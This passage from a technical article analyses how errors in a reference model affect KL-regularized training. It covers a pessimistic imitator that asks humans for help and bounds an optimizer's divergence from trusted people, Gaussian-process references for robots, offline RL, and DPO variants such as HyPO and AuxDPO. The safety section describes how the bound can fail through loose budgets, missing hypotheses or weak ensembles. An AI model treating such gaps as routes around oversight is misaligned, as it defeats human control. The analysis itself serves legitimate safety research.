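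where the minimum runs over the plausible hypotheses ν. These minima usually add up to less than one. The imitator uses the leftover probability, θ, to ask a demonstrator to choose the action instead.

Suppose that an agent can take actions A, B and C, and that three hypotheses with equal weights are all plausible.

| | A | B | C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
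| Hypothesis 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | – |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | – |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.277 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |

If the average is the reference, an agent with a budget of 3.8 nats can choose C every time. If Hypothesis 1 is true, people never choose C, so the KL divergence from that agent's behaviour to theirs is infinite. An agent with any finite budget can never choose C if the minimum is the reference.

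The same rule handles the teacher from the previous section, who might permanently stop answering when it first snows. If the hypothesis that she stops has a thousandth of the weight of the hypothesis that she always answers, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ keeps both in the plausible set. When it snows, each hypothesis gives zero probability to the behaviour the other predicts, so the imitator is certain to ask for help. The teacher answers the pupil, which rules out the hypothesis that she stops, and the imitator can then continue without help.

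### Why a budget now carries over to people

Assume that the trusted policy τ is one of the plausible hypotheses. The minimum over the set can't be higher than τ's own probability, so the log-error δ = log(π̂_ref/τ) is never positive. For every sequence of actions,

log(π/π̂_ref) ≥ log(π/τ),

and averaging over the tuned policy's actions gives

KL(π||τ) ≤ KL(π||π̂_ref).

Any policy within 10 nats of the reference is therefore within 10 nats of the trusted people.

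The proof requires the imitator's hypotheses to include the exact trusted policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is infeasible in many settings, because a computational model of a person will always differ from the person. They think it plausible that a good enough approximation would also keep bad events unlikely, but they don't prove it.

The trusted policy must also stay in the plausible set as the weights change. The paper proves that it always will with probability at least 1 − α/w(τ), where w(τ) is the policy's initial weight. If that weight is one in a million, 99 percent confidence requires an α of 10⁻⁸ or less. The designer doesn't know which hypothesis is true, or they wouldn't need an imitator, so they have to guess the weight. The paper offers no general method for doing so.

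A large KL budget can be dangerous even when both conditions hold. If the trusted people do something harmful one time in a thousand, a policy can do it every time and stay within 6.9 nats of them. The method protects most firmly against things the people never do, because the reference then also gives those things zero probability.

Rescaling the minima so that they add up to one removes the guarantee. In the example, rescaling turns (0.5, 0.1, 0) into (0.83, 0.17, 0), which gives B more than its probability of 0.10 under Hypothesis 1. If the agent has to act and makes only a single choice, a fixed penalty weight has the same effect, because normalizing the exact solution cancels any factor common to all the actions. C still has probability zero, but the tuned policy can choose B more often than it would have with the true policy as its reference.

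### The cost of asking for help

Disagreement among the hypotheses uses up the KL budget even if the agent behaves exactly as people would. A policy that always acts for itself diverges from the pessimistic reference by at least log[1/(1 − θ)] per choice. In the example this is log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, so a budget of 20 nats allows at most 39 such choices. A policy that copies Hypothesis 1 perfectly uses slightly more, 0.53 nats per choice.

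Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer decline to act, which is its only option if the reference gives every action zero probability. A designer can encourage it to act whenever its KL budget allows by assigning zero utility to any history that ends in a refusal, but Cohen and colleagues would prefer it to ask a person for help.

How often it must ask is the main practical question. The available result is

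E[θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …] ≤ |𝒜| α⁻³ (24/w(τ) + 12),

where θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |𝒜| is the number of possible actions. This result applies to the imitator acting alone, without an optimizer that might steer toward unfamiliar situations. Since the infinite sum is finite, the probability of asking must approach zero. The number of requests can still grow forever. For example, if θ_t were 1/√t, the sum of cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and two million times in the first trillion.

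Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also tried the imitator on a toy problem, in which an employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each hypothesis gives every feature a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each client, so there are 531,441 hypotheses. A client quits if they notice that the recommendations don't follow the right probabilities. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

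That is 1.5 percent of all steps but about 4 percent of actual recommendations, because the employee has nothing to do in five-eighths of the steps. The theorem's bound is far too loose to predict such a low number. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, as in these runs, and equal starting weights, its right-hand side is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The bound is so high partly because it depends on the cube of 1/α, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda don't know whether that dependence is necessary. They suggest that letting the demonstrator make every choice at first would often help, by raising the weight of the true hypothesis before the imitator takes over.

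Pessimism may also limit what the agent can achieve. Cohen and colleagues expect decently superhuman performance, but not the best possible, because forbidding radically inhuman behaviour also forbids some brilliant behaviour. Cohen and Hutter had earlier applied pessimism to a reinforcement learner in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The learner's performance approaches at least that of its human mentor, while it asks for help less and less. They expected it to do modestly better than the mentor, but argued this only informally.

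### Whether an ensemble is good enough

The pessimistic imitator, like the Bayesian one, is intractable as defined, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it as a reference. They wrote in 2024 that no state-of-the-art language model was trained in a way that reflected the idea.

An approximation that takes less compute is to train several networks and take the minimum of their probabilities. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant kind of hypothesis.

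The minimum forbids C only if the ensemble includes Hypothesis 1, the one hypothesis in the table that forbids it. Without Hypothesis 1, the minimum becomes (0.5, 0.25, 0.02), and an agent needs only 3.9 nats to choose C every time, barely more than the 3.8 nats it needed with the average. Networks with the same architecture and training data may all lack the hypothesis that matters, and they may then make similar predictions in exactly the situations where the imitator should have asked for help.

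An ensemble of ordinary language models also can't rule out a response entirely, because each model gives every token some probability, but it can make the response much harder to reach. Suppose four models give a dangerous response a probability of 10⁻³ and a fifth gives it 10⁻⁸. A policy that always produces this response has a KL divergence from the reference of 7.1 nats if the reference is the models' average, and 18.4 nats if it is their minimum. Whether that prevents the response depends on the KL budget and on whether the fifth model also gives dangerous responses a low probability in new situations.

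### Good responses that the policy cannot learn

Suppose Hypothesis 3 in the table is correct, so people choose C one time in twenty, and C earns the highest reward. The pessimistic reference still gives C zero probability, and no amount of reward changes that. Asking for help can correct this mistake, whereas an ordinary fixed reference has no such way to recover. If a demonstrator chooses C even once, Hypothesis 1 is refuted, and the minimum for C rises to 0.02.

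A nonzero probability that is far too small delays learning or prevents it in practice. Suppose a good response should have a reference probability of 10⁻³ but has 10⁻⁹. For the exact optimal policy to give this response half the time, its reward must exceed that of the alternatives by 20.7β instead of 6.9β. Under a KL budget, a policy that always gives this response uses 20.7 nats instead of 6.9. Training may never reward the response, because a policy that starts from the reference would produce it about once in a billion samples.

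Supervised fine-tuning guards against this error better than against the opposite one, because of the direction of the divergence it minimizes. If people choose an action 5 percent of the time and the reference gives it a probability of 10⁻⁹, the extra loss is about 0.84 nats, which is large enough to notice. But this protection covers only situations in the training data. Elsewhere, the model can be confidently wrong without raising its training loss.

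### When confidence grows away from the data

Rudner, Lu and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated robots in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. Their reference is a neural network, trained on expert demonstrations, that predicts an average action μ₀ and a variance σ₀² for each state of the robot. Training maximizes the probability of the expert's actions, so the network's capacity goes toward fitting the states the expert visited. Nothing in the loss keeps the variance large in other states.

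In a task where a robotic hand opens a door, the reference's predicted variance was small along the expert's trajectories and fell to nearly zero away from them. It kept falling as training continued. The reference was therefore most confident where it had no data, although it should have been least confident there.

For a one-dimensional action, if the policy has mean μ and variance σ², the divergence is

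KL(π||π̂_ref) = log(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − ½.

The reference variance is in the denominator. Suppose the policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean is 0.5 away from the reference's. With σ₀² = 0.01 the divergence is 12.5 nats, and with σ₀² = 0.001 it is 128 nats. Training also uses the slope of the reference's log-density,

−(a − μ₀)/σ₀²,

which grows from 50 to 500 in size at the policy's mean. These very large gradients pull the policy toward μ₀, although in an unfamiliar state μ₀ is little more than a guess.

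Suppose the right reference for that state has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. If the actual reference has a variance of 0.001, the log-error on an action 0.5 from the mean is about −122, and the action would need an extra advantage of about 122β to compensate.

The experiment with artificially narrowed references, described earlier, used constant variances of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. The mean stayed fixed, so the experiment separates the effect of excessive confidence from that of a worse prediction. Rudner and colleagues also tried smaller variances, but the gradients became too large for the computer to represent.

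Several obvious repairs did not work well:

- A minimum variance keeps the divergence finite, but it doesn't make the reference less certain in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. All the fitted network references in the study, including the ensembles, already had a floor of about 0.01.
- An extra reward for spread-out predictions during training reduced the collapse, but the variance was still higher near the demonstrations than away from them. Penalizing large network weights did not solve the problem either.
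- A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so its gradient grows in proportion to 1/σ₀ instead of 1/σ₀². It gave a slight improvement over learning without demonstrations on one walking task, but the policy learned nothing useful on the two hand tasks.
- Averaging an ensemble of networks prevented the collapse in some regions away from the data but not in others.

### A reference that admits uncertainty

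Rudner and colleagues' remedy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes predictions by comparing a new state with the states in its data. Its variance is small near the demonstrations but returns to a large default value far from them, so the penalty there is weak and the policy can explore.

They tested the new method on three simulated walking robots, with 15 expert demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, and on two tasks for a five-fingered hand, rotating a pen and opening a door, with 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each. The hand earned a reward only for completing the task. The new method beat all the alternatives on the walking tasks and matched or beat them on the hand tasks. With it, the hand opened the door in 90 percent of attempts within 100,000 steps of practice. The best earlier method needed four times as many steps, and most of the others learned nothing useful.

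A further test on the door task shows that the variance was responsible. Every reference in this test had the Gaussian process's average predictions, and simply taking the average action opened the door about 80 percent of the time. With the Gaussian process's variance, the tuned policy succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles, the references were overconfident, and the tuned policies reached at most 20 percent before getting worse.

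This also counts against using an ensemble as a low-compute measure of uncertainty, though the evidence is mixed. On one of the walking tasks, an ensemble of 15 networks was competitive with the Gaussian process when both had all 15 demonstrations. With only one demonstration, the ensemble fell further behind, while the Gaussian process did as well as it had with 15. None of these tests involved taking the minimum over an ensemble, as the pessimistic imitator would.

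Rudner and colleagues describe the extra computation as modest, which is fair for small datasets. With 1,000 data points, a round of training on a walking task took 16 seconds instead of 12. With 15,000 data points it took 47 seconds, almost four times as long as with a neural network. The computation needed to evaluate the reference grows with the square of the number of data points, so the method would be hard to apply to the datasets used to train a language model.

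In an unfamiliar state, the Gaussian process spreads its probability widely and lets the policy explore, whereas the pessimistic imitator withholds probability and calls for a person. Exploration makes sense for a simulated hand, which can drop a pen thousands of times without harm. When one mistake could be catastrophic, a wide reference is risky because it gives the optimizer the same freedom in new situations that made the Bayesian imitator unsafe.

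### The dispute over estimated behaviour policies

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning disagreed about how much errors in a fitted reference matter. An offline agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and cannot try new ones. Its estimates of an action's value are often far too high when the records rarely contain that action. Many methods therefore penalize departures from the behaviour policy, the policy that produced the records. Since this policy is usually unknown, they fit a model to the recorded actions and use it as the reference in the penalty.

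Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found little evidence that fitting the behaviour policy hurt performance. They compared four penalties on four simulated robots, using five datasets of a million steps for each robot. Two of the penalties, including the usual KL divergence, used a fitted behaviour policy. The other two instead trained a second network to distinguish the learned policy's actions from the recorded ones. No penalty was consistently better than the rest, and all improved considerably on the behaviour policy. The versions without a fitted policy were more sensitive to their settings, perhaps because they have to train two competing networks.

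This result is weaker evidence than it may seem that errors don't matter. For each method and robot, Wu and colleagues searched over six learning rates and five penalty strengths, and chose the best combination by testing in the real environment. A weaker penalty can partly compensate for a reference that is too narrow, so this tuning could hide the error. The network that replaces the fitted policy also makes errors, so equal performance doesn't prove that either was accurate. With a million steps of data, the fitted policy probably had few gaps. In preliminary trials with smaller datasets, Wu and colleagues had trouble finding settings that worked reliably across repeated runs.

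Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, reached a different conclusion when they let the agent keep practising after offline training. New experience then keeps changing the mixture of policies behind the data, so the model fitted to the data has to be updated. On a simulated running robot, the model's log-likelihood on the data fell as new data arrived. An offline method that relied on such a model started well but improved very slowly. Loosening its constraint instead caused an initial drop in performance.

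Their solution keeps the exponential form of the exact optimum without computing the behaviour policy's probabilities. The optimum is proportional to

π_b(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/λ),

where π_b is the behaviour policy, A is how much better action a is than the policy's average in state s, and λ plays the role of β. Recorded actions are already samples from π_b. The agent can therefore imitate them with weights, by maximizing

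E[log π(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/λ)]

over the data. A poor density estimate cannot distort this update, because the update contains no density estimate. The method solved the pen task in 120,000 steps, and most of the alternatives could not solve the two harder hand tasks in the time allowed.

Nair and colleagues offer the fitted model's falling accuracy as a possible explanation, but their evidence is a correlation. In Nair and colleagues' own comparison, Wu and colleagues' method did as well as theirs on the running robot. Later work suggests that the quality of the value estimates also matters. *BRAC+* (2021) proves that these estimates can diverge even with a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. It adds a correction for this and replaces noisy estimates of the KL divergence with an analytical upper bound. Together, these changes improved on the basic methods by 40 to 87 percent while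 keeping the penalty.

*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) agrees with Nair and colleagues about training on new experience after offline training. It explains that methods with direct constraints struggle because they must re-estimate the behaviour policy whenever the data change. Methods that don't estimate the behaviour policy can add the new experience to the old.

The two findings are compatible if the harm depends on which situations the policy reaches. Wu and colleagues fitted a model once, to a large dataset, and never let the agent add to that data. Nair and colleagues let the agent reach situations that the model described badly. Their solution was to remove the explicit reference, but Rudner and colleagues later kept one, a Gaussian process, and did better than Nair and colleagues' method on the walking tasks and the door task. A fitted reference can therefore be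 useful if its uncertainty is realistic.

### From robots to language models

The robot experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used small networks with continuous actions. A language model's reference has two advantages. Its probabilities come from a known network, so nobody has to re-estimate them as the policy generates new text. It also chooses among discrete tokens, so overconfidence causes smaller errors than in a narrow Gaussian. For example, if a token is 1,000 times less likely than the most likely token, sharpening the model with a temperature of 0.7, as Ziegler and colleagues did, makes it about 19,000 times less likely. That is a log-error of roughly −3, compared with −122 in the robot example.

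Errors of this size can still add up over a long response. Suppose a good proof contains 20 unusual steps and the reference gives each of them half the probability it should. The reference then underestimates the proof's log-probability by 13.9 nats, which alone exceeds a budget of 10 nats. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* found that models underestimate the probability of rare sequences, so an error in this direction is plausible. DAPO drops the KL penalty, which removes this obstacle from the objective.

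A developer could instead adapt the weighted imitation used by Nair and colleagues, fine-tuning a model directly on people's responses and weighting each by exp(r/β). With enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, the result would approach the optimum for the trusted policy, with no error from a fitted reference. Samples from the reference model would not work, because they already contain its errors. However, high-reward responses would dominate the weights, so if people wrote few of them, the model would learn mostly from a handful of examples.

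## A wrong reference inside direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) includes the reference model's log-probabilities in its training loss instead of using a separate KL penalty. An error in these log-probabilities therefore changes both the policy that DPO trains toward and how strongly each pair of responses affects training.

### From the exact solution to the loss

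Taking the logarithm of the exact solution, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

The loss for training a reward model, −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore replaced each reward with its log ratio and trained the policy directly on the preference pairs. Let Δ be the policy margin, log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), and let Δ_ref be the same difference under the reference. The DPO loss for one pair is then

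−log σ(β(Δ − Δ_ref)).

This loss depends on how far the policy margin exceeds the reference margin. But the reference is not used when the model generates text, so the sign of Δ alone determines which of the two responses is more likely.

If a share α of people prefer y_w, the average loss over their answers is lowest when σ(β(Δ − Δ_ref)) equals α, which means

Δ = Δ_ref + (1/β) log[α/(1 − α)].

When preferences follow the formula behind the reward model, log[α/(1 − α)] is the reward difference, and direct preference optimization has the same exact optimum as training with an explicit KL penalty. Any error in the reference margin therefore shifts the policy margin by the same amount.

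Suppose β = 0.1 and 70 percent of people prefer y_w. The second term is then 8.5 nats. A reference margin of −3 gives a policy margin of 5.5, so the ideal policy ranks the pair correctly. A reference margin of −20 gives a policy margin of −11.5, so the ideal policy makes the less popular response about 100,000 times as likely as the more popular one. At β = 0.01 the second term is 85 nats, enough to override either reference margin.

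*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* notes that most preference datasets contain only one label per pair, or only the majority's choice. The observed share is therefore 1, so the loss keeps falling as the policy margin grows. A network that could fit every pair separately would eventually overcome any finite reference margin, but real networks share weights between pairs, and developers stop training long before that.

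Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, has a finite target even when a pair has only one label. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives its loss as (β(Δ − Δ_ref) − 1)², which is lowest at Δ = Δ_ref + 1/β. With β = 0.1, a pair that starts at Δ = −15 should end at Δ = −5, with the rejected response still more likely than the preferred one.

### What the ideal assumes

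The formula for the ideal margin gives the exact optimum only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the formula the reward model uses. Some preferences don't fit any reward. For example, if most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three reward values can reproduce all three majorities.

A single reward can also hide disagreement between groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with two or more types of user, nobody can learn the ranking of responses by average reward from pairwise choices without information about the annotators. Suppose A is worth 2 more than B to 60 percent of users, and B is worth 5 more than A to the rest. A wins 53 percent of comparisons, although B's average reward is 0.8 higher. DPO would then favour A even with a perfect reference.

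The ideal also needs data that cover all the responses the policy might produce. The DPO loss stays the same if training lowers the log-probability of both responses in a pair by 10 nats. The lost probability must move to other responses, which can be ones that are not in the data. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty applies to the policy's own samples, so it can counteract this shift.

Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that DPO and similar methods need "global coverage" to guarantee convergence to the optimal policy. This means that for every possible policy π, the average of π(y)/μ(y) over that policy's responses must be at most some constant C, where μ is the distribution that supplied the data. A policy that always gives the same response y has a ratio of 1/μ(y), so every possible response needs a probability of at least 1/C under μ. For long texts, C would have to be extremely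 large. Online reinforcement learning needs this bound to hold only for the optimal policy.

The last assumption is that the policy can represent the ideal margins. A small or rigid policy may be unable to make one response more likely without changing others, and the resulting errors look like those caused by a bad reference.

### A training signal that fades early

Training follows the gradient of the loss. Its slope with respect to the policy margin is −βw, where

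w = σ(−β(Δ − Δ_ref)).

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and determines how strongly a pair influences the policy. If training starts from the reference, Δ equals Δ_ref and every pair has a weight of ½, however badly the reference ranks it.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the DPO weight can then shrink while the policy still favors the rejected response. Suppose β = 1, the reference margin is −3, and training has raised the policy margin to −1. The policy still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one, but the weight has fallen to σ(−2), or 0.12. Without the reference in the loss, it would be σ(1), or 0.73. By the time the two responses are equally likely, the DPO weight is below 0.05.

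Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. The fading is a fault only if the reference should not have favoured the rejected response so much. A relative margin of 2 corresponds to 88 percent of people preferring y_w. If that is the true share and the designer wants the reference's probabilities as a starting point, the policy has already reached the exact optimum.

The example also uses a much larger β than most DPO training does. At β = 0.01, the value in Yuan and colleagues' controlled comparison, the policy margin has to rise 200 nats above the reference margin before the weight falls to 0.12. At that β, a reference margin of −3 would hardly weaken the signal. But margins add up over all the tokens in a response, so they can be much larger in magnitude. For a pair with a reference margin of −100, the weight at β = 0.01 is still 0.27 when the policy gives both responses equal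 probability.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves that the policy ranks a pair correctly exactly when the DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(−βΔ_ref). For a pair with a reference margin of −3, the loss starts at 0.69 and has to fall to 0.55 at β = 0.1, or to 0.05 at β = 1. For a margin of −30, it has to fall to 0.05 even at β = 0.1. Average loss can therefore fall a lot while many pairs stay in the wrong order.

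### How often the reference disagrees with the labels

Yuan and colleagues measured reference margins on the training pairs of UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs. They used three versions of Llama-3-8B as references: the pretrained model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model after further training with SimPO, which uses no reference model. The stronger references had negative margins less often, but about 45 percent of pairs still had one under the SimPO model.

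The reference was not necessarily wrong about all 45 percent of those pairs, because the labels in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's scores, which can be mistaken. Length also affects the figure, because Yuan and colleagues compared the total log-probabilities of whole responses. If each token has an average log-probability of −1, a preferred answer that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one has a total 50 nats lower. Even a model that imitated human writers perfectly would give most long answers a lower total probability than short ones. SimPO trains the average log-probability per token, so it does not directly train the total margin to be positive.

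### Clipping the reference margin

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces a negative reference margin with zero. The loss becomes

−log σ(β(Δ − max{0, Δ_ref})).

(Raheja and Pochhi describe a different method, also called HyPO, that adds a KL penalty, computed on fresh samples, to DPO.) Pairs that the reference ranks correctly keep their ordinary DPO loss. In the example with margins of −3 and −1, the weight is 0.73 under HyPO instead of 0.12 under DPO. At β = 0.01 and a reference margin of −100, it is 0.73 instead of 0.5 from the first step, so HyPO also gives misranked pairs more influence before any fading occurs.

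The cleanest test trains HyPO and DPO from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model, which also serves as the reference, with the same data, learning rate and β = 0.01. After one pass through UltraFeedback, the DPO policy ranked 55.9 percent of held-out pairs correctly and the HyPO policy 60.4 percent. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of instructions on which GPT-4 judges the responses, HyPO beat DPO in 55.9 percent of head-to-head comparisons (the match with DPO's ranking accuracy is a coincidence). Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses raised DPO's ranking accuracy only to 56.3 percent, so just making those responses more likely did not have the same effect.

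The headline gain is much larger: HyPO's scores on AlpacaEval and a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, were on average 41.2 percent higher than DPO's in relative terms across two Mistral-7B and two Llama-3-8B models. But this version of HyPO also used a SimPO-trained reference and required every pair to exceed its clipped margin by a further 10 nats, while the DPO baseline did neither. In an ablation on the Llama models, full HyPO scored 8.9 points above DPO on average, and clipping alone accounted for 4.7 of those points. HyPO also did better than DPO with a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, with Qwen-2.5-7B and on another preference dataset.

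HyPO scored lower than DPO on grade-school mathematics problems for three of the four models. With the instruction-tuned Llama model, accuracy was 74.8 percent before preference training, 73.5 percent after DPO and 70.3 percent after HyPO. These results don't support Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that HyPO maintains or improves performance on every knowledge and reasoning test they ran. The runs can't show whether clipping or the other changes caused the drop.

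Clipping sometimes discards correct information. If a label is wrong and the reference correctly disagrees with it, HyPO pushes the model harder toward the mistake than DPO does, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. This could matter a great deal with noisy human labels, such as those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT.

The correction is also one-sided. If the reference favours the preferred response far too strongly, HyPO keeps the whole margin, and the ideal policy inherits the exaggeration. The clipped loss also doesn't correspond to a single corrected reference, because whether HyPO clips a margin depends on which response was labelled as preferred. Suppose people are evenly split between two responses and the reference favours one of them by 3 nats. DPO's ideal policy keeps the 3 nats. HyPO clips the margin for the half of the labels that disagree with the reference and keeps it for the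 other half, so its ideal policy favours that response by 1.5 nats. HyPO's loss therefore matches neither the original reference nor a neutral one, and the exact formulas for KL-regularized policies no longer apply.

### Rankings before and after training

In 2024, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* examined how often DPO corrects the reference's mistakes. The researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, with three random seeds each. In the Pythia run that the paper describes in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the initially misranked training pairs when validation loss reached its minimum. The loss had fallen mostly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

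The researchers took four public models tuned with DPO or RLHF and tested them on pairs that several people had labelled. The models ranked 40 to 42 percent of the pairs correctly, whereas the exact optimum would have ranked a median of 93 to 99 percent correctly, depending on the model, over a range of values of β. Comparing average log-probabilities per token raised the models' accuracy to 53 or 54 percent, so length explains part of the poor result. The researchers doubt that this adjusted measure is useful in practice, because nobody knows how to sample from length-normalized probabilities.

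In this data, then, most of the reference's errors were small enough for the ideal policy to correct, but the trained models fell short of that policy. A rough calculation suggests why. If the loss on a pair falls from 0.69 to 0.60 at β = 0.1, its policy margin has risen only about 2 nats. That is enough to correct a pair that started at −1, but not one that started at −10. At β = 0.01, the same fall in loss corresponds to about 20 nats.

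*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, also from 2024, found the pattern this predicts. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback at several values of β and measured the accuracy of the policy and of the implicit reward on held-out pairs. The policy is correct when Δ is positive, and the implicit reward, β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], is correct when Δ exceeds Δ_ref. The table gives both accuracies as percentages of pairs.

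| β | Policy, mistral-7b | Policy, tulu-2-7b | Implicit reward, mistral-7b | Implicit reward, tulu-2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 43.5% | 43.9% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 46.2% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| 0.05 | 51.3% | 48.3% | 74.4% | 77.8% |
| 0.02 | 54.4% | 53.6% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 68.0% | 76.6% | 75.0% |

The implicit reward was about equally accurate at every β, so the models learned which responses the labels favoured. At β = 0.1, though, training changed the policy margins too little to overcome the reference. Lowering β closed most of the gap, but tulu-2-7b produced degenerate text at β = 0.005, even though it ranked 68 percent of pairs correctly.

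More recent measurements are mixed. In 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported 55.9 percent for DPO, lower than the 60.5 percent in the table for the same dataset and β. They used a different model and trained for one pass through the data, versus up to three in the older study, so the difference is weak evidence about whether DPO itself has changed.

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) reports much better results for DPO. The researchers trained three models, from Qwen3-0.6B to Llama3.1-8B, on 80 percent of a dataset and tested them on the rest. DPO raised ranking accuracy by 40 to 77 percent relative to the starting model. One of the two datasets paired correct and incorrect exam answers, which may be easier to reorder than long chat responses. When the researchers trained on UltraFeedback and tested on these datasets, the changes ranged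 from a fall of 8 percent to a rise of 14 percent. DPO can therefore correct many of a reference's rankings when the training pairs closely resemble the test pairs, but the improvement may not carry over to other data.

A model can get better at ranking two fixed responses while getting worse at writing its own. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, the Pythia model's ranking accuracy at first rose together with its win rate, the share of its responses that GPT-4 preferred to a baseline's. Once the weights had moved far enough from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The other 2024 study found that a model trained with a reference-free objective ranked 69.7 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 60.5 percent for the best DPO model, but its answers were about twice as long and scored lower on AlpacaEval.

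### When the policy class is at fault

DPO can reverse preferences even when the reference is exactly what the designer wants. Gopalan and colleagues show this with three responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference gives each a probability of one-third. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, which sets the three probabilities in the proportions

e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1.

Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. No value of θ can raise both relative to the third.

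Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. People usually prefer the first, so DPO raises θ to about 1/β. With β = 1, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The best response is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to about 1.84. This happens even though the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reference covers every response. Neither unlimited data in the same proportions nor a better optimizer would help. HyPO would give the same result as DPO, because all the reference margins are zero.

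Gopalan and colleagues explain the failure as a projection. Each policy implies a set of rewards through its log ratios, and DPO chooses the implied rewards that best match the observed preferences, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If the policy class can express the true rewards, DPO finds them. Otherwise, its result depends on how often each pair appears. In the example, comparing mostly the first and second responses would make θ about −1/(2β) and favour the best response. For large β, reinforcement learning with the true reward gives the same value regardless of the mix of pairs, because it optimizes average reward directly.

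Changing the proportions of the pairs in the training data can help distinguish errors caused by a wrong reference from errors caused by a limited policy class. In the ideal case with a flexible policy, a wrong reference margin shifts the result by the same amount however often each pair appears. If the result changes with the proportions, the policy class may be too limited. The test is not conclusive for a real model, because small samples and incomplete training can also make the result depend on the proportions.

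Language models have billions of adjustable numbers, but Gopalan and colleagues point out that there are far more possible prompts and responses. A model therefore usually can't represent some of the true rewards. This doesn't show that limited capacity caused the poor rankings in the 2024 experiments. The Pythia model ranked more of its training pairs correctly after it had begun to overfit, so it could represent many of the rankings it had failed to learn earlier.

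Their own remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to the implied reward of every response in the training data. A penalty steers the corrections toward reward changes that would not affect the reinforcement learning solution for the same policy class, at least when β is large. In the three-response example, AuxDPO can add 1.5 to the implied reward of each of the first two responses. With θ = −1/(2β), this matches all three comparisons, up to a constant that doesn't affect preferences.

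AuxDPO improved ranking accuracy more than DPO did in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and training data. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama3.1-8B answered 39.3 percent of MMLU-Pro exam questions correctly with AuxDPO and 27.1 percent with DPO, up from 25.4 percent before training. These gains are consistent with the theory, but they don't prove that a limited policy class caused DPO's lower accuracy, because AuxDPO's corrections could also help by compensating for mistaken labels.

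## When the reference must also describe where the data came from

Some methods related to DPO use the reference model both to define the behaviour the policy should stay close to and to supply the probability with which each recorded response appeared in the data. A model can suit one use but not the other. For instance, a team may want to stay close to its own fine-tuned model but have only comparisons between responses from other companies' models.

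### Reweighting recorded responses

Let μ be the source policy, which generated the responses in the data. A developer can use old comparisons to evaluate a new policy π, because the average of any quantity f under π is also a weighted average under μ:

E_π[f(y)] = E_μ[f(y) π(y)/μ(y)].

Importance sampling weights each response by π(y)/μ(y), so a response that π produces three times as often as the source counts three times. If nobody knows μ, the developer has to put the reference in the denominator instead, which makes each weight wrong by a factor of μ(y)/π̂_ref(y). This factor can become very large over a long response. If the source gives each of 300 tokens 5 percent more probability than the reference does, the weight is about 2.3 million times too large.

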